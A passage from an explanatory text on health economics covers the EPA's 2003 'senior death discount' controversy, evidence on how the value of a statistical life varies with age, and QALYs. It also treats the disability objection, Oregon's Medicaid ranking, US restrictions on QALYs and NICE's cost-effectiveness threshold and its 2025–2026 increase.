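The 37 percent came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003). The results of the survey by Jones-Lee, one of the economists who had answered Broome in 1979, suggested that older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, released an American study in April 2002 that found no meaningful variation with age. EPA published its analysis five months later. Jones-Lee told the *Miami Herald*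 in 2003, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure."

Kniesner and Viscusi object to using a British survey at all. Britain and the United States differ in incomes and VSL estimates, and also in health insurance and public pensions, which affect how much an older person can afford to pay for safety. The survey also produced a range of estimates, and some of the differences by age were not statistically significant. OMB and EPA officials eventually reached a similar view of the evidence and stopped using it.

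### Protest and withdrawal

In early 2003 EPA officials went on a "listening tour" to ask older people about environmental health. At several stops the audience wanted to discuss the analysis instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a hearing at the University of California, Los Angeles, at the end of April, where demonstrators wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off". Environmentalists had named the method the "senior death discount". A 67-year-old activist brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair, and another speaker promised that "Seniors' votes will not be discounted 37%."

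Graham replied by email that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely counted life years when it evaluated drugs, and gave the two values per year. His officials said they were not considering the lower value for any future regulation. NRDC was unconvinced because an analysis for a proposed diesel rule still contained a 35 percent cut, now among the sensitivity tests at the end.

On May 7, 2003, EPA Administrator Christine Todd Whitman withdrew the method, saying, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use an age-adjusted analysis in decision making." She also indicated that the idea had come from OMB. Graham told the *New York Times* that the overall approach was valid and that the problem with this factor was technical.

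The main response in Congress came from Joe Lieberman, the senior Democrat on the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. In a letter of May 20, which appears in the committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), he called the discount "immoral and discriminatory". He asked Graham to explain why he and Whitman disagreed, to list every environmental analysis that had used a lower value for old, sick or disabled people, and to disclose his office's conversations about the method with people outside government.

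In a memo on May 30, Graham told agencies to stop using the 37 percent factor and to use the same VSL for people of all ages. He still wanted them to present results using both the VSL and life years, with a larger value per year for older people, because a simple life-year calculation could greatly understate the benefits of rules that mainly protect them. The Center for Effective Government objected that no such increase could solve the problem, since older people would still have fewer years to count. This objection is right for any modest increase, as the $273,000 figure shows. That September, OMB (2003) issued Circular A-4, new instructions on regulatory analysis that placed more emphasis on cost-effectiveness analysis, in which agencies often count life years.

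### Evidence on age and willingness to pay

Officials outside the United States also adjusted for age. Canadian officials in 2000 used a VSL 25 percent lower for people over 65 when they assessed tobacco labelling, and the European Commission advised member states in 2001 to use a value that declines with age.

Economic theory does not settle how the VSL should change with age. An older person has fewer years left to protect, which should lower the amount she will pay to reduce her risk of death. But she may have more money to spend on safety than a young person, who cannot easily borrow against future earnings. Models with limits on borrowing therefore often predict that the VSL rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls.

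Wage data show this inverted U. Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi compared workers of different ages in the 1990s and usually found the highest value among those aged 35 to 44. Some of the gap between generations arises because younger workers can expect to earn more over their lifetimes. After allowing for this in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, they found that the value peaked at 46 and was about 35 percent lower at 62. Kniesner and Viscusi convert these values to 2022 dollars, giving $6.1 million at 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62.

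The pattern depends heavily on how an analyst measures danger. Older workers have fewer accidents but are more likely to die from them, and a 60-year-old in manufacturing is 80 percent more likely to be killed at work than a 30-year-old. Suppose two workers each earn $100 extra for their risk, but the older one actually faces twice the danger. An analyst who gives both the industry's average risk will make the older worker's VSL look twice as high as it should relative to the younger one's. Aldy and Viscusi applied several methods to the 6,000 older people in EPA's long-term estimate for 2010, in 2000 dollars:

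| Method | Benefit for people 65 and over, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Same VSL for all ages, $6.3 million | 37.8 |
| EPA's 37 percent cut | 23.8 |
| Wage data, with job risks by age | 22.9 |
| Wage data, with industry average risks | 36.0 |
| Same value for every life year, about $275,000 | 15.9 |

So EPA's discount was close to what the better wage data implied, even though it came from a survey that its own author would not defend. But those data stop at age 62, so they cannot confirm the discount for people over 70. Aldy and Viscusi had to assume that people in their seventies and eighties have the same VSL as workers around 60.

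Surveys can include people whom wage data leave out. In 2011 Glenn Blomquist, Mark Dickie and Richard O'Conor published a survey on treatments that reduce the risk of dying from asthma. The implied VSL for adults stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, peaking at $9.4 million at 66, then fell to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92 (in 2022 dollars). An earlier Canadian survey by Alan Krupnick and colleagues found no decline before 70 and a drop of roughly 30 percent after it. Together, the evidence supports some decline very late in life but gives little support for cutting the value by more than a third at age 70.

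### Counting years or counting people

The best argument for counting years of life is that regulators can only postpone death, and postponing it by thirty years is worth more than postponing it by thirty days. In a June 2003 article, Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute imagined a fire chief with one pump and two fires, one threatening 11 people in a nursing home and the other 10 toddlers in a nursery. If he counts deaths, he must go to the nursing home, and few people would want him to. Counting years also treats people more equally than it first seems to, because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old under the same rule.

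The argument for valuing life years instead of lives is most persuasive when the extension is very short. If some of the deaths in daily pollution studies are of people who would have died within weeks anyway, valuing each of those deaths at $6 million puts that price on a few weeks of life. Kniesner and Viscusi accept the use of life years in such cases, for example for a drug that slightly extends the lives of terminally ill patients.

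The Center for Effective Government answered Hahn and Wallsten by saying that a real town would buy enough pumps. This avoids the moral question, but it identifies a difference between fires and air pollution. EPA had to decide how much power companies should spend, not whom to save when it could prevent only a fixed number of deaths. A lower value for older people would reduce the spending without saving any more children.

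Counting years also requires putting a value on each year, and the simplest method values every year the same. The National Research Council's *Estimating the Public Health Benefits of Proposed Air Pollution Regulations* (2002) illustrates this method with a value of about $140,000 a year, which values protecting an 80-year-old with eight years left at a little over $1.1 million. Aldy and Viscusi tested the assumption of a constant value on wage data and rejected it. In the later figures, the value of a year peaks at $686,000 at age 54 and is still higher at 62 than at 39, so people with fewer years left appear to value each one more.

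Defenders of equal treatment can also object that poor people and people with chronic illnesses or disabilities tend to have fewer years left to live, so an agency that values a 75-year-old's death less for that reason would have to value theirs less too. Better data cannot answer this objection. EPA's alternative estimate already took the health of the likely victims into account. An agency that refuses to value poor people's deaths less, despite evidence that they would pay less to reduce their risk of dying, needs a reason to treat age differently.

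The Federalist Society's *The Benefits and Costs of Sound Economics* attributes the whole dispute to non-economists confusing economic value with moral value. That would be a good reply if the VSL only measured willingness to pay. But EPA had already departed from willingness to pay by ignoring income, partly for moral reasons, so the protesters could reasonably ask it to ignore age too. Viscusi's own writing shows how hard it is to separate economic from moral value. In 2007 he and Aldy argued that whether the VSL should vary with age was not a matter of equity and should depend on estimates of what people would pay. By 2024 he and Kniesner were defending one value for all ages as fair in most contexts, although their figures still showed the VSL rising and then falling with age.

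In 2007, Aldy and Viscusi also guessed that few people would have objected if EPA had raised the value of children's lives instead. The fate of the CPSC's guidance on children suggests that they were too optimistic.

### The return in climate policy

Kniesner and Viscusi argue that the senior discount resurfaced in 2022 in estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases. Deaths from heat are the largest part of that damage, and they fall mostly on people over 65. By their account, EPA's 2023 estimates are based on a 2022 study by Tamma Carleton and colleagues. The study divides the agency's standard VSL by the years a person of median age has left, which gives about $326,000 for each year of life in 2022 dollars. It then multiplies that figure by the remaining life expectancy of each age group.

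The resulting values are $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40, $4.8 million at 70 and $2.8 million at 80. A 70-year-old's death counts for 62 percent less than a 40-year-old's, a bigger cut than the one that drew protesters to the Los Angeles hearing. Kniesner and Viscusi add that the method understates the value of each year, because it divides by all remaining years without discounting the later ones, and that it does not account for evidence that a year becomes more valuable with age. In 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it, which left this calculation with little use in federal rules.

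American agencies now generally use the same VSL for adults of all ages. The FDA still uses life years in some of its analyses, and Graham's advice to give older people's years a larger value remained in the 2023 edition of Circular A-4. EPA's turbine rule of January 2026 leaves avoided deaths from fine particles out of its monetized total, regardless of age.

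## Turning length and quality of life into one number: the QALY

EPA's alternative estimate for Clear Skies counted years of life, so a year in constant pain weighed as much as a year in good health. Many treatments affect the quality of people's lives but not the length, and health services needed a measure that records both. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) multiplies each year of life by a score for health in that year, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Two years at 0.5 count the same as one year at 1. The best-known user is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS in England.

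### From a questionnaire to a score

The patient first describes her health on a questionnaire. NICE prefers the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, she picks one of five levels for each of these, from no problems to the most severe. Her answers form a five-digit code, from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst state, and there are 3,125 possible combinations. The older EQ-5D-3L has three levels and 243 combinations.

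Members of the public then rate each state, usually through a method called time trade-off. An interviewer asks a respondent to imagine ten years in the state, followed by death, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until she has no preference between the two. If seven healthy years seem as good to her as ten years in the state, the state scores 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

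Some respondents would rather die at once than live for ten years in a very bad state. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, explains that such states need negative scores because being dead is fixed at 0. In recent surveys, respondents imagine ten years of full health followed by the ten bad years, and say how many healthy years alone would be as good as all twenty. A respondent who answers five would give up five healthy years to avoid the bad ones, so her score for the state is (5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

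The British survey of the 1990s used another method for these states. Respondents compared immediate death with ten years of life, made up of a period in the state followed by x years of full health. The raw score is −x ÷ (10 − x), which reaches −9 when x is 9, so a few such answers could pull an average far below zero. The researchers therefore rescaled the score to −x ÷ 10, which gives −0.9 for the same answer. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports the criticism that scores above and below zero may not be comparable because they came from different procedures.

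There are too many states, 3,125 in all, to interview people about each one. For the new British scores, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) describes interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023, each of whom valued ten states. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and a statistical model estimated the values of the rest.

The older model, which Paul Dolan published in 1997, can be worked by hand. It starts at 1, subtracts 0.081 if the patient has any problem, and then subtracts an amount for each problem. A patient with some trouble walking, some trouble with usual activities and moderate pain scores 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.691. If her pain becomes extreme, the deduction for pain rises to 0.386 and the model subtracts another 0.269 for having an extreme problem, which leaves 0.159. The worst state scores −0.594.

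### Comparing two treatments

An analyst multiplies each quality-of-life score by the time spent at that score and adds up the results. Suppose a patient would live ten years at 0.6 without treatment. Drug A gives her two more years at the same score. Drug B does not extend her life but raises her score to 0.75.

| Option | Years | Score | QALYs | QALYs gained | Extra cost | Cost per QALY gained |
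|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new drug | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | | | |
| Drug A | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 1.2 | £24,000 | £20,000 |
| Drug B | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | £45,000 | £30,000 |

The example leaves out the discounting of later years. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per additional QALY, so drug A passes easily and drug B falls within the range.

### The new British scores

NICE long relied on scores from the 1990s survey. Researchers published a set for the EQ-5D-5L in England in 2018, but NICE declined to use it after an independent review questioned some of the interviews and the modelling. Analysts converted EQ-5D-5L answers into scores on the old scale, a workaround that ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) calls methodologically inferior. On 27 August 2026 NICE adopted the new UK scores for adults.

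Pain still counts most. Anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for more, and mobility and self-care for less, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. The worst state, at −0.567, scores about the same as it did, but most other states score higher. When Cheng and colleagues applied both sets of scores to the answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 health survey, the average was 0.833 on the old scale and 0.891 on the new one.

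Higher scores make extra years more valuable and leave less room for improvement within each year. Suppose the patient in the example now scores 0.7 instead of 0.6, and 0.8 instead of 0.75 with drug B. Drug A then gains 1.4 QALYs at about £17,000 each, while drug B gains only 1.0, at £45,000, and fails.

These figures are invented, but the real results look similar. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reran the economic models behind 39 past NICE decisions with the new scores. The table gives the median changes.

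| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group includes treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. NICE (2026) accepted that some disabled people could lose, among them people with multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It expected little harm to access, because most of these medicines add so few QALYs that a small price cut would greatly reduce their cost per QALY, but companies would have to make those cuts. The industry's trade association did its own review of 71 appraisals, and Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on its behalf that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association has an interest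 in higher prices, but its review and NICE's agree on which medicines do worse.

NICE describes the new scores as a more accurate picture of what the public wants. They are more recent, and the researchers checked the interviews more carefully. But Cheng and colleagues are more cautious, because the questionnaire, the interview method and the model all changed along with public opinion, and there is no outside standard for checking which scores are right.

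### Who answers the questions

Patients describe their own health, but NICE requires the scores to come from a representative sample of the UK public. The usual defence is that the public pays for the NHS and anyone may one day need it. But most respondents are imagining a condition they have never had, and they may picture the shock of losing an ability and overlook how people adapt. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the general public scored life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients scored it at 0.56. Sweden's drug-pricing agency prefers scores from people who live with the condition.

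Switching to patients' scores would help disabled people in some cases and hurt them in others. Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.6 and people who have it score it at 0.8. Using the patients' score, five more years of life with the condition would count as 4 QALYs instead of 3. But a cure that lasts ten years would count as 2 QALYs instead of 4, because patients who rate their lives highly appear to have less to gain. A health service using their scores would pay more to keep them alive and less to treat the condition.

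The wording of the question matters too. In a time trade-off, people answer questions about their own health, not about what the health service should do for others. OHE notes that when researchers ask the public how to spend money on patients near the end of life, many prefer improving quality to extending life, whereas the new scores favour extending life. People could give both answers sincerely, but NICE has to choose which one to build into the calculation.

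Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents score a state at 0.9 and half at 0.3, the official score is 0.6, which none of them gave. Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, questions the routine use of this average and the scoring of dead as zero.

### The disability objection

A drug that gives five more years to people whose condition scores 0.6, without improving the condition, gains 5 × 0.6 = 3 QALYs per patient. A drug that gives five more years to people in otherwise full health gains 5. At £30,000 per QALY, the health service would pay up to £90,000 per patient for the first drug and £150,000 for the second. If a condition scores below zero, extending a patient's life counts as a loss.

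NICE appraises a medicine for everyone who would take it rather than ranking individual patients this way, so a disabled person with an infection gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. The objection therefore matters most for medicines that extend life with a disabling condition, such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known case against the QALY in "QALYfying the Value of Life" (1987). He accepted that a person might prefer one healthy year to three years of discomfort, but argued that this does not show that society should save someone who would have one healthy year over someone else who would have three uncomfortable ones. In his view, both have an equal claim because both want to go on living. He also described what later writers called double jeopardy, in which someone suffers a disability and then has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment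 because of it.

Harris's argument exposes a gap in the method. In time trade-off, people make choices only about their own lives, so economists need a further reason to add the answers up across people. Alan Williams, the British economist who did most to promote QALYs, argued that a health service with a fixed budget should do as much good as it can, because money spent on a smaller benefit for one patient denies a larger one to another. On this view, ignoring the size of the benefit is unfair to the patients denied the larger one.

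In 1995 the philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues, including the economist Jeff Richardson, answered the double jeopardy argument with a thought experiment. You must choose a rule for deciding which of two patients a hospital saves, before you know which patient you will be. One would live five years in full health and the other five years at a quality of life of 0.6. A rule that saves the first gives you an expected 2.5 QALYs and one that saves the second gives 1.5, so a self-interested person would choose to save the first. Their argument works if people care only about their expected QALYs. Someone who also wants the same chance of survival whichever patient she turns out to be would choose a coin toss, which gives 2.0, and the thought experiment doesn't show that she is irrational.

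The economists' other reply is harder to answer. Suppose officials counted every extra year as 1, whatever the patient's condition. Saving someone with a quality of life of 0.6 for five years would then count as 5. If doctors also cured her condition, that would add 5 × 0.4 = 2, for a total of 7. Saving someone already in full health would count as only 5, although both patients end up with five healthy years. To make the totals equal, officials would have to count the cure as 0. Peter Ubel, Jeff Richardson and José Luis Pinto Prades called this the "QALY trap" in 1999.

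Equal-value life years are meant to avoid the problem. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American group that assesses drug prices, reports them alongside QALYs. Each year of life that a treatment adds counts as about 0.85, roughly the average score of the general population, no matter who the patient is. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count the same as in a QALY. Five added years are worth about 4.25 for everyone.

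The method removes the penalty for disability, but it ignores quality of life during the added years. Suppose two drugs each give the same patients five more years, one at a quality of 0.6 and the other at 0.8. The drugs add 3 and 4 QALYs, but both add 4.25 equal-value life years. The patients would surely prefer the second drug, yet under this measure there is no reason to pay more for it. Reporting both measures, as the institute does, lets officials see when the choice of measure changes the result.

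### Oregon's ranking, 1990–1993

Oregon tried to rank nearly all the services in a public health programme. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for poor people. According to CancerNetwork, a child with leukaemia was then refused a transplant, and the resulting protests led the state to rethink how it paid for care. Under the new plan, Medicaid would cover everyone below the federal poverty line, but for fewer services. A commission of five physicians, four consumers, a public health nurse and a social worker would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would fund them in order until the money ran out.

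The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked about 1,600 pairs by cost per QALY, using quality scores from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. The physician David Hadorn gave examples from the list in "Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon" (1991). Capping a tooth cost about $38 and raised the patient's score by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, cost $4,015 and raised the score by 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to a little under $120 per QALY, and tooth capping ranked just ahead of the surgery. Splints for jaw pain ranked just ahead of removing an inflamed appendix.

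The arithmetic was correct. For the price of one ectopic pregnancy operation, the state could have capped about 105 teeth, and either choice would have gained about 34 QALYs. Hadorn argued that people feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, which a ranking by cost per QALY leaves out. His argument resembles Schelling's observation about the named, sick child.

Poor data also distorted the list. The commission's chair, an accountant, expected to work quickly from computerised data, then found that most of the cost-effectiveness evidence did not exist. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 ranking with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found practically no correlation (−0.08). So the first list is weak evidence of what a careful ranking by cost per QALY would look like, although better data would not have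 removed the problem of the teeth.

The commission abandoned the list and made a new one. It ranked broad categories of care, placed services within them, and moved items by hand where the order looked wrong. The new method no longer used cost directly, according to Hadorn in *Oregon priority setting process*. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the 1991 list had 709 entries, starting with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ending with treatment for babies born without brains. Legislators funded the first 587.

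On August 3, 1992, the US health department refused Oregon the federal permission it needed to change its Medicaid programme. The department's analysis, which Terdal (2024) submitted to Oregon's legislature with *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, found "considerable evidence" that the list valued a disabled person's life less than other lives, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. It argued that the telephone survey had turned stereotypes into numbers, since people without disabilities consistently undervalue life with a disability. Oregon's commission had itself noticed that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than others did.

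Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The department tested this with the state's own statistics and found that replacing the survey's scores with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. The department also pointed out that the plan would cover liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) but not for alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690), with no apparent medical reason.

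A better survey would not have satisfied the department, because it also objected to the commissioners' hand adjustments. These favoured treatments that restored "quality of life" and "ability to function", and the department objected on the grounds that those values rank a person without a disability above a person with one. Yet most medicine aims to restore function, and a ranking that ignores function cannot distinguish a treatment that lets a patient walk again from one that does not. The department did allow Oregon to consider cost and other factors that take no account of disability.

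Oregon dropped the survey scores and ranked services mainly by whether treatment prevented death. Cost played a minor role, and the commissioners used their own judgement for much of the rest. The Clinton administration approved the revised plan, with conditions, in March 1993, and it began in 1994. The commission later brought back a measure similar to the QALY, called "healthy life years". In February 2024 a committee of the Oregon House backed a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

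### American limits on QALYs

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress restricted the use of QALYs. The law set up a research institute to compare treatments and barred it from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also barred the health secretary from using QALYs, or a similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability", as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Researchers may still calculate QALYs, and private insurers may still use them.

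The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, called for wider limits on the use of QALYs in a 2019 report, *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*. It pointed to other countries where disabled people had lost access to treatment. These cases do not separate the effect of the QALY from the effect of a price limit, because a country that counted every added year equally would also refuse some drugs if they were too expensive.

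The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, forbids officials to use research in a way that treats extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as less valuable. The health department went further in May 2024 with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The rule bars state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals from denying or limiting care using a measure that discounts "the value of life extension on the basis of disability". It does not name the QALY, and it does not rule out methods such as equal-value life years.

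The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend the Medicare restriction to other federal programmes, but it did not become law. Representative Kat Cammack introduced a similar bill in June 2025. According to Congress.wiki (2025), it would cover Medicare, Medicaid, children's health insurance and federal employees' health plans, and neither federal nor state officials could waive it. In January 2026, former members of Congress from both parties again called for a ban in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026). They write that the 2010 law barred Medicare from using QALYs in coverage and payment decisions, a broader claim than the law's wording about thresholds supports. They also object that the government still allows the measure in health care for veterans.

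## The price limit for a QALY, and who may change it

To decide whether a health service should buy a drug, officials have to count the QALYs it adds and set the most they will pay for each one. Congress stopped Medicare's officials from using such a limit, while NICE has applied one openly since 2004. NICE's board kept the same figure for more than 20 years. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the limit as part of a trade deal with the United States, and ministers then gave themselves the legal power to set it.

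### The cost-effectiveness ratio

NICE compares a new treatment with the care that patients already get. Its analysts divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)

Suppose current care costs £24,000 over a patient's lifetime and gives her 4 QALYs. A new drug raises the cost to £60,000 and gives her 5.25 QALYs. Each extra QALY then costs £36,000 ÷ 1.25 = £28,800, just under a limit of £30,000. But trials usually end long before patients die, so analysts have to estimate how long the benefit lasts. If they assume that it fades sooner and she gets only 5.1 QALYs, each extra QALY costs £36,000 ÷ 1.1 = £32,727, which is over the limit.

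The company could still win approval by cutting its price. For 1.1 extra QALYs the NHS would pay up to £33,000 more than it pays for current care, so a discount of £3,000 would be enough. If the limit rose to £35,000, the NHS would pay up to £38,500 more, and the company would not need to cut its price. A higher limit therefore raises the price of some drugs that the NHS would have bought anyway. In NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach*, officials accepted that the limit can affect prices and that some companies might want to delay their appraisals until the higher limit applied.

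NICE uses a range to leave its committees some discretion. They usually accept a treatment below the bottom of the range. Within it, they consider how certain the evidence is and whether the QALY misses some of the benefit. Committees were less strict under the old rule than DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) suggests, since it describes any medicine above £30,000 per QALY as not cost effective. Helen Dakin and colleagues modelled NICE's past decisions in 2015 and estimated that a treatment costing £40,000 per QALY had an even chance of approval.

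### Willingness to pay and health lost elsewhere

The limit can stand for the most that society is willing to pay for a QALY. Economists could then estimate it with surveys, as they do for the VSL, and the 2022 edition of HM Treasury's Green Book used £70,000 on this basis. But the limit can also stand for the health that the NHS gives up when it spends the money. The NHS has a fixed budget each year, so money for a new drug comes out of other care, such as operations or nursing. On this view, the limit should equal what the NHS spends to produce one QALY in the care it would cut. If that cost is k, then:

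net health effect = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ k

The drug that gains 1.25 QALYs for £36,000 takes 1.2 QALYs from other patients if k is £30,000, so it does slightly more good than harm. If k is £15,000, it takes 2.4 QALYs from them, and each prescription leaves NHS patients as a whole 1.15 QALYs worse off.

Willingness to pay can be far above k when the budget is too small. If the public would pay £70,000 for a QALY and the NHS can produce one for £15,000, that is a good argument for giving the NHS more money but a poor one for buying drugs at £70,000 per QALY, because the same money would produce more than four times as much health in ordinary services.

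In 2015, Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, and his colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure k. They compared local NHS bodies' spending on each area of medicine with local death rates, estimated how many deaths extra spending prevented, and converted the result into QALYs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* gives York's estimates as between £5,000 and £15,000 per QALY. The top of that range is half of NICE's old upper limit of £30,000, so by these estimates a drug approved at that limit would take at least two QALYs from other patients for each one it provided.

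The method has weaknesses. Sicker areas get more money, so a simple comparison would make spending look useless, and the researchers had to correct for this with statistical assumptions that others dispute. Death rates reveal little about mental health care or maternity services, so the team had to extrapolate to those services. The estimate also describes average responses to changes in funding, and nobody records which services managers cut to pay for a particular drug. Still, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), the ministry responsible for the NHS, has used £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments, and no comparable evidence puts the NHS's cost of producing a QALY at £30,000.

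### Why the limit did not move

NICE opened in 1999 without an explicit limit. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DHSC's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains that the range reflected patterns in the committees' past decisions and was "a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access". So NICE did not derive it from what the public would pay for a QALY, or from the health lost when money is spent on one treatment instead of others.

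British consumer prices rose by about three quarters between 2004 and 2025, so the upper limit would have had to rise above £50,000 to keep pace. Whether NICE should have raised it depends on what the limit represents. If it represents willingness to pay, it should have risen with prices and incomes. If it represents displaced health, York's estimates imply that it was too high and that inflation was gradually reducing the error.

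DHSC and NICE each describe the limit as the other's decision. DHSC points out that only NICE's board could change it, and that the board had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. NICE replies that the government should decide how much to spend on health, and that no government had chosen to change the core limit. Because the board had to look only at health, it would have struggled to justify a rise against York's evidence. Cutting the limit would have meant refusing more drugs, which was already hard at £30,000.

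### The exceptions

NICE added exceptions when particular refusals became hard to defend. In August 2008 it published a draft decision rejecting four drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and patients protested. In January 2009 it told its committees to give extra weight to treatments that extended life by at least three months for people who normally had less than two years to live. It approved one of the four drugs, sunitinib, that year. The government then set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised.

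| From | Exception | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Life-extending treatment near the end of life | Up to about £50,000 per QALY |
| 2011 | Cancer Drugs Fund | Separate budget outside NICE's limit until a reform in 2016 |
| 2017 | Ultra-rare diseases | £100,000 per QALY, rising to £300,000 for very large gains |
| 2022 | Severe diseases, replacing the end-of-life rule | QALYs count 1.2 or 1.7 times |

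To apply the severity weights, analysts compare the QALYs a patient can expect under current care with those of a healthy person of the same age and sex. The weight is 1.2 if the patient loses either at least 12 QALYs or at least 85 percent of the healthy total, and 1.7 if the loss is either at least 18 QALYs or at least 95 percent. Suppose a woman would expect 15 QALYs without her disease and has 1 left. She has lost 14, or 93 percent, so each QALY a new drug gives her counts as 1.2. If she had half a QALY left, she would have lost 97 percent and the weight would be 1.7.

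A weight of 1.7 raised the effective upper limit from £30,000 to £51,000 per unweighted QALY, close to the limit under the old end-of-life rule. In evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry, NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, said the weights let it pay 20 or 50 percent more, but 1.7 allows 70 percent. NICE also goes above its standard limit in other cases. It pays about 10 percent more on average for some potentially curative treatments, and it allowed a higher price for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease because of the health inequalities that patients face.

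These exceptions respond to the feeling that a health service should try to rescue people who are dying, which also upset Oregon's ranking. Evidence that the wider public wanted them is mixed. Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes surveyed 4,118 British adults for a 2013 study and found support for giving priority to severe diseases, but not for a premium at the end of life, special funding for rare diseases or a separate cancer fund. NICE's move to severity weights in 2022 brought it closer to these views, though it kept the much higher limit for ultra-rare diseases. Each exception takes money from the care of other NHS patients, and no one, including those patients, can tell which of them lost care.

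### The trade deal and the rise

The government announced the deal on 1 December 2025. The United States promised to charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. Britain agreed to raise the standard limit to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY and to double spending on innovative medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP over ten years. DHSC announced the same month that companies would repay 14.5 percent of their NHS sales of newer medicines in 2026, down from 22.5 percent in 2025, under a rebate scheme that limits the drugs bill.

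The lower end of the limit rose by 25 percent and the upper end by 17 percent, far less than prices had risen since 2004. Officials presented the increase as a way "to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies in the UK" (NICE 2025), not as a correction for inflation or a new estimate of what health is worth. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* welcomed a formal way of changing the limit but asked whether any evidence supported the new numbers. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association founded OHE, so it is not a habitual opponent of higher drug spending.

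Ministers had no legal power to order the change. On 9 December, eight days after announcing it, DHSC opened a five-week consultation on regulations that would let the health secretary direct NICE on the limit. They would also remove NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that followed from such a direction. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. The table shows how many respondents disagreed with each proposal.

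| Proposal | All (203) | Professionals (80) | Organisations (76) | Individuals (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the power to the standard threshold | 115 | 49 | 32 | 34 |
| Apply it to all NICE guidance that recommends spending | 107 | 54 | 17 | 36 |
| Drop NICE's duty to consult on directed changes | 155 | 61 | 60 | 34 |

The 57 percent who disagreed with limiting the power did so for opposite reasons. Many wrote that ministers should not have the power at all, while others wanted ministers to have more. Among business respondents, 62 percent disagreed with the limit. Some respondents asked ministers to lower NICE's discount rate or make NICE count economic effects outside the health service. The 76 percent who objected to dropping the duty to consult are easier to interpret because organisations and individuals agreed. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure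 public opinion.

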